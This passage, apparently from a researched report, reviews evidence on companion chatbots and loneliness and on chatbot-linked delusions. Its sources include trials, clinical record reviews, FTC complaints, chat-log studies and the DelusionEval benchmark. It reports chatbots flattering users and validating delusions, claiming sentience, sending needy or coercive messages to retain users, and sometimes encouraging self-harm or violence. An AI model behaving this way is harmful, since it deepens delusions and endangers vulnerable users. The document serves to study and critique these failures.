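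An experiment with strangers can't show how such replies affect someone like Damien after a year with the same persona. They might affect him more, since he has more to lose. They might also drive people away. When the researchers showed the same replies to another group, the needy and coercive ones made people more likely to say they would quit the app. The hint at one more thing didn't have this effect, so it is the most tempting for a company to use.

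### Heavy use and loneliness

The best-known research on heavy use concerns ChatGPT, which is not a companion app. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., March 2025) reports a trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

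Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but the heaviest user averaged almost 28. The researchers adjusted for starting scores, age and gender, and found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. In their regression, each extra unit of daily use predicted a rise of 0.03 in loneliness (on a scale of 1 to 4), a rise of 0.10 in dependence (1 to 5) and a fall of 0.05 in socialising (0 to 5).

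A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports a correlation of −0.22 between time spent using ChatGPT and the change in how much people socialised over the month. The relationship is real but weak, with time spent accounting for about 5% of the variation in that change.

It is also unclear what caused what, because the researchers assigned each person's type of chatbot at random but let participants choose how long to use it. Long conversations may have taken time away from friends. Loneliness may also have led people to talk to ChatGPT more, and there is some sign of this, since people who socialised less at the outset went on to use it slightly more. Or something else could have caused both. For example, a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have seen fewer people and chatted more,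 and her starting score would not have reflected the breakup.

Overall, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised less, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. Most participants had never used a companion app.

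Phang and colleagues also ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and analysed 4,076 survey replies. Emotional conversation was rare for most people, even among heavy users of the voice feature, but a small number showed signs of it in more than half their chats, so an average across all users could hide serious harm to a few.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned how warm each person's AI was, which avoids part of the problem of establishing cause. Over a month, warmth made no measurable difference to loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing, but it did increase attachment. An AI can therefore make people want it more without making them feel any better. This comparison doesn't test whether using a chatbot at all makes people lonelier, because everyone in it used one.

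### Reported benefits

The strongest claim of benefit comes from the Stanford survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom (3%) said without being asked that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Almost two thirds reported some benefit. When asked how Replika had affected their relationships with people, 23% said it had encouraged those relationships and 8% said it had displaced them, while most gave no answer either way.

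Thirty people volunteering such an account is hard to dismiss, but the sample leans towards satisfied users. Maples and colleagues recruited from the app's mailing list and required more than a month of use, which excluded anyone who quickly gave up on Replika. They relied on self-reports and had no comparison group of similar students who didn't use the app. The data date from late 2021, when Replika combined its language model with scripts by clinical psychologists and referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines. The results may not apply to a site where strangers write the personas.

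Some users reject the idea that they need protecting. Sara Megan Kay, who has had a Replika husband called Jack since 2021, told Axios that people like her know what they are getting into: "We're lonely, not stupid." She says Jack sometimes disagrees with her, which suggests that constant agreement is not the only appeal.

How much a companion chatbot seems to help depends on what it replaces. In one trial De Freitas describes, students who texted daily with a randomly chosen human peer became less lonely than those who texted with a supportive chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. The chatbot is the worse choice for someone who could text a peer, but it may still help someone who has nobody to text, at least for the evening.

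## Wired on chatbots and delusions, from September 2025

In the autumn of 2025 Wired covered people who seemed to have lost track of what was real while using a chatbot, often ChatGPT rather than a companion app. The three people in Sam Apple's earlier feature, by contrast, knew that their partners were software. This account of Wired's two main articles on the subject is second-hand.

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality, which can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking. By mid-2025 the press was using "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis, to describe delusions or psychosis that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use.

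### How a chatbot can reinforce a delusion

The usual explanation begins with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, told Scientific American in *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that models do this because training rewards them for responses people like. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot extremely sycophantic, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*.

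One flattering reply probably does little harm, but it stays in the prompt, and later replies build on it.

Suppose Owen, who has slept badly for a week, types, "There's been a grey van outside my flat since Monday. I think my old employer sent it." A good reply would mention ordinary explanations, such as a neighbour's builder, and ask how he is sleeping. A sycophantic model replies that he is observant and that the timing is suspicious. When Owen asks what the company could want, that remark is part of the prompt, so the model suggests a motive that fits it, perhaps that he saw something he shouldn't have. The next day his phone crackles during a call, and the model connects the noise to the van and the motive. Owen observed only a van and a crackle, and the model added the rest, but to him it looks like someone else's independent conclusion.

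People had delusions about technology long before chatbots. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, note that patients in different decades have believed that radio, television or websites were sending them messages. They add that psychological treatment balances support with gentle confrontation, and that a therapist should never collude with a delusion. Unlike a radio, a chatbot can answer, and the model goes along with Owen's delusion.

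### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Robert Hart's Wired article *AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All*, published on 18 September 2025, found that clinicians disagreed about the term "AI psychosis". Several psychiatrists objected that the reported cases involved delusions but not the other features of psychosis.

The best evidence for that objection at the time was a review of 17 cases reported in the press, by Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues. They found three recurring themes: people believed that they had discovered something about the nature of reality, that the AI was sentient or divine, or that they had a romantic or other bond with it. Morrin told Scientific American that the cases showed clear signs of delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thought. DIGIT reports that he later proposed "AI-associated delusions" as a better name.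 But reporters do not carry out psychiatric examinations, so some of these people may have had symptoms that the press did not report.

Hospital cases look more like psychosis. The patient in one of the first published case reports arrived agitated and disorganised, with pressured speech and racing ideas as well as delusions. So the accuracy of "rarely" in Hart's headline depends on whether one looks at people who talk to journalists or people admitted to hospital.

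The name "AI psychosis" suggests that chatbots give healthy people a serious mental illness, the claim with the least evidence behind it. In their preprint, *Delusions by design*, Morrin and colleagues said it was unclear whether chatbots had caused, or could cause, psychosis in anyone who was not already vulnerable.

### The complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

On 22 October 2025 Wired reported on 200 complaints about ChatGPT to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which it had obtained through a public records request. In at least seven, the complainant blamed ChatGPT for a mental health crisis, according to B2B News' *ChatGPT accused of causing paranoia, delusions in users* (2025).

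Seven of the 200 complaints to the FTC, or 3.5%, blamed ChatGPT for a crisis, but that percentage doesn't measure how common such crises are among users. Another 200 complaints about billing would have halved it without any change in users' health. Dividing seven by ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time gives about one case per 114 million people, which is just as misleading because it assumes that everyone harmed by a chatbot writes to the FTC. Someone who still believes a delusion has no reason to complain about it.

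In August, before Wired's report, Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* covered 93 complaints from the previous year, which Gizmodo had obtained through its own records request, and printed several of them. A mother in Utah wrote that ChatGPT was telling her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, that he should not take his medication and that his parents were dangerous. A user in Virginia in their early sixties had come to believe that assassins were hunting them, and had been awake for over 24 hours. When they asked whether the story was real, they wrote, ChatGPT either said yes or answered in poetic language that sounded like confirmation.

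The Virginia complaint contains the phrase "real, unfolding spiritual and legal crisis", which B2B News quotes from Wired's story. The two outlets evidently received some of the same complaints, so adding their totals would count some complaints twice. FedScoop obtained a different set, also of about 200, through another request, but its *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* covers several companies, including xAI and Anthropic.

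The FTC had removed the names, so Gizmodo could not verify the accounts. Some are hard to interpret. A complaint from Washington state alleges that ChatGPT spent nearly an hour assuring the user that they were not hallucinating and then took it back. The complaint also describes itself as "admissible testimony from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT helped to write it. The Utah complaint is more useful because it comes from the user's mother and makes a modest claim. She thought that ChatGPT was making her son's delusions worse, not that it had started them.

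### Causing, worsening or featuring in psychosis

A chatbot could cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, worsen an illness that had already begun, or feature in a delusion that would have formed anyway, as a television might.

In November 2023, well before the press reports, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard hypothesised that chatbots might trigger or worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, he thought the conversations seemed realistic while few people understood the technology, which left room for paranoia.

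*“You’re Not Crazy”* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from the University of California, San Francisco, that shows how hard it is to isolate a chatbot's part in a user's delusions. Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional, had no history of psychosis and knew how language models work. After 36 hours without sleep, she asked GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, whether her dead brother had left an AI version of himself for her to find. ChatGPT warned that it could not replace him or download his consciousness, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it told her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". She was in a psychiatric hospital hours later.

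The chat logs show ChatGPT encouraging the delusion as it formed. But Ms. A was also short of sleep, taking a prescription stimulant, being treated for depression and, by her own account, inclined to magical thinking. The delusions returned three months later, after she had stopped antipsychotic medication, gone back to the stimulant and slept badly while travelling. By then ChatGPT ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the delusions arose largely without its encouragement.

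Pierre and colleagues accept that the relapse supports the idea that the chatbot's role was coincidental. The relapse is not conclusive, since she was still using ChatGPT heavily and a second episode may take less to trigger than a first. They conclude from the logs that ChatGPT helped the original delusion form. That seems right, but nobody can say whether she would have become ill without it.

Østergaard's group searched the medical records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls these cases the tip of the iceberg, because the search could find only what staff had written down. Such notes have become more common, and he thinks this is partly because staff are more aware of the problem. The group said it had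 not shown a direct causal link.

In the second review, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) sorted cases by the role that AI played. They searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. Among patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, they found 28 whose chatbot use had made their psychosis worse, or 0.013% of everyone whose records were searched. In another 28, AI appeared in the delusions but the notes mentioned no chatbot use, which makes these patients the clearest examples of AI merely featuring in an illness.

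| Role of the chatbot | Meaning | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Validated distorted ideas and worsened existing symptoms | 18 |
| Object | Became the focus of the delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst | Set off new symptoms in someone previously healthy | 3 |
| Co-author | Developed a harmful story with the patient through dialogue | 0 |
| None of these | | 1 |

Three catalyst cases among more than 200,000 patients are weak evidence that chatbots cause psychosis, especially since a patient can look healthy in the records and still be vulnerable. The 18 amplifier cases are stronger evidence that chatbots worsen it. The researchers probably found no co-author cases mainly because they read clinicians' notes, not the conversations.

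Of the 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI for harmless things like recipes. Bergson and colleagues take this as a sign that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. The difference could also arise because clinicians question new patients more closely about what they have been doing. Most of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but far more people were also using chatbots by then.

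In another similar case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026), the clinicians thought the chatbot was one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour, treatment and decline, but not the main cause of the psychosis.

Overall, the clinical evidence supports Østergaard's hypothesis for people who are already ill or becoming ill. To test whether chatbots cause psychosis in others, researchers would need to follow a large group from before any of them fell ill and compare heavy users with similar people who used chatbots little or not at all.

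### What the chat logs show

Medical notes rarely include what the chatbot wrote. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people, many from a support group, who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand, agreeing with the model's labels 78% of the time.

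More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, but that figure overstates the problem because it includes summarising what the user has just said, which good therapists also do. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of messages, which is a more telling figure, and implied that they were sentient in 21%.

The logs also show delusion alongside the kind of attachment described in Apple's feature. All 19 people expressed romantic interest in the chatbot or a platonic bond with it, and all treated it as sentient. After either side sent a romantic message, the conversation continued for more than twice as long on average. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have stayed longer and expressed romantic interest.

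Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 10%. Users wrote about hurting other people in 82 messages. The chatbot discouraged violence after only 17% of these and encouraged it after a third.

This is good evidence that chatbots gave such replies to deluded people. It can't show how common that is, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who felt harmed and left out logs without signs of delusion. They had no logs from unharmed users, who may also get plenty of flattery.

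*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, then tested whether newer models behave better. It gave models 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of these users, each cut off after a certain user message, and scored the next reply. The table shows how often the replies had delusional content, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient.

| Source of the reply | Delusional content |
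|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

The researchers chose these conversations because they had gone badly, so the rates are far higher than in ordinary use. For the same reason, almost any second attempt would look better than the original. GPT-4o produced most of the original replies, and its rate fell from about 86% to 50% when it tried again. GPT-5.4 should therefore be compared with the 50% rate, and it still did much better. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI has since released newer models than any in the test.

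The test is also relevant to the loop in Owen's conversation. When the researchers added 100 more of the earlier messages to the prompt, GPT-5.4's rate of delusional content rose by about 4 percentage points, even after they controlled for how often the earlier replies had contained such content. With 350 extra messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user was suicidal rose from 30% to 41%. Length itself seems to weaken a model's safeguards, in addition to any effect of what the model has already agreed to. But the earlier replies came from the original chatbot, and a better model might never have let the conversation get that far.

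### OpenAI's estimate

Five days after Wired's story on the complaints, OpenAI published a figure with users as the denominator. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that about 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, the estimate implies

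800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week,

as The Decoder also worked out.

These are possible signs detected by an automated system, not diagnoses. OpenAI warns that detecting anything so rare produces false positives. Suppose that 100 people in a million have a condition, and a test is right 99% of the time. It will catch 99 of the 100 but also flag 1% of the other 999,900, or almost 10,000 healthy people, so about one flag in a hundred would be correct. The post gives no error rate for OpenAI's system, so the true number could be well below 560,000. It could also be higher, because the system will miss people who hide their beliefs or express them calmly.

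The estimate doesn't show what caused the signs either. Any group of 800 million people will include many with psychosis or mania, and some will mention it in their chats. To judge whether ChatGPT adds to the number, researchers would need to know the rate of psychosis and mania among similar people who don't use it.

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's figures, but the similarity means little because the figures measure different things. Theirs is the share of one hospital's mental health patients whose psychosis a chatbot made worse over more than three years. OpenAI's are shares of users and messages in a single week, regardless of the role ChatGPT played.

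### OpenAI's response and the suits against it

OpenAI published the estimate along with changes to ChatGPT. More than 170 clinicians had helped write better responses, helped test the model or advised on the company's approach. OpenAI trained the model to avoid affirming beliefs that might come from a delusion, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models, gave more people access to crisis lines and added reminders to take breaks.

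OpenAI reported that the updated GPT-5 gave 65% fewer unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations than the version of 15 August. On a set of deliberately hard test conversations, its score rose from 27% to 92%. Clinicians who compared it with GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable responses. They agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI set the standard in each case. *DelusionEval*, which OpenAI and Google partly funded, supports the direction of the change, since it found that GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o.

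OpenAI also said that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations, and gave the example of a test in which users asked for self-harm instructions. This is compatible with the failures *DelusionEval* found, because a model can refuse every request for instructions and still fail to talk someone out of self-harm.

By then OpenAI was facing claims like Megan Garcia's against Character.AI. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued. The FTC's inquiry into AI companions began before Wired's story about the complaints. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025), his September remarks on the inquiry, opens with Raine's death. That November, two legal groups filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote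 to chatbot companies to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

Zane Shamblin's family also sued. Shamblin, a 23-year-old student in Texas, had started using ChatGPT for homework. PolitiFact reports that, according to the family, the conversations became intensely emotional after GPT-4o came out, and he and the chatbot were eventually saying "I love you" to each other. He died by suicide in July 2025. The suit was still pending that December.

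A plaintiff who blames ChatGPT for a delusion has to separate the chatbot's effect from those of lost sleep, drugs and earlier illness, as Ms. A's doctors did. It may be easier to show that OpenAI could have built a safer product. The company raised its own test score from 27% to 92% in about seven weeks, and a lawyer will ask why it hadn't done so sooner.
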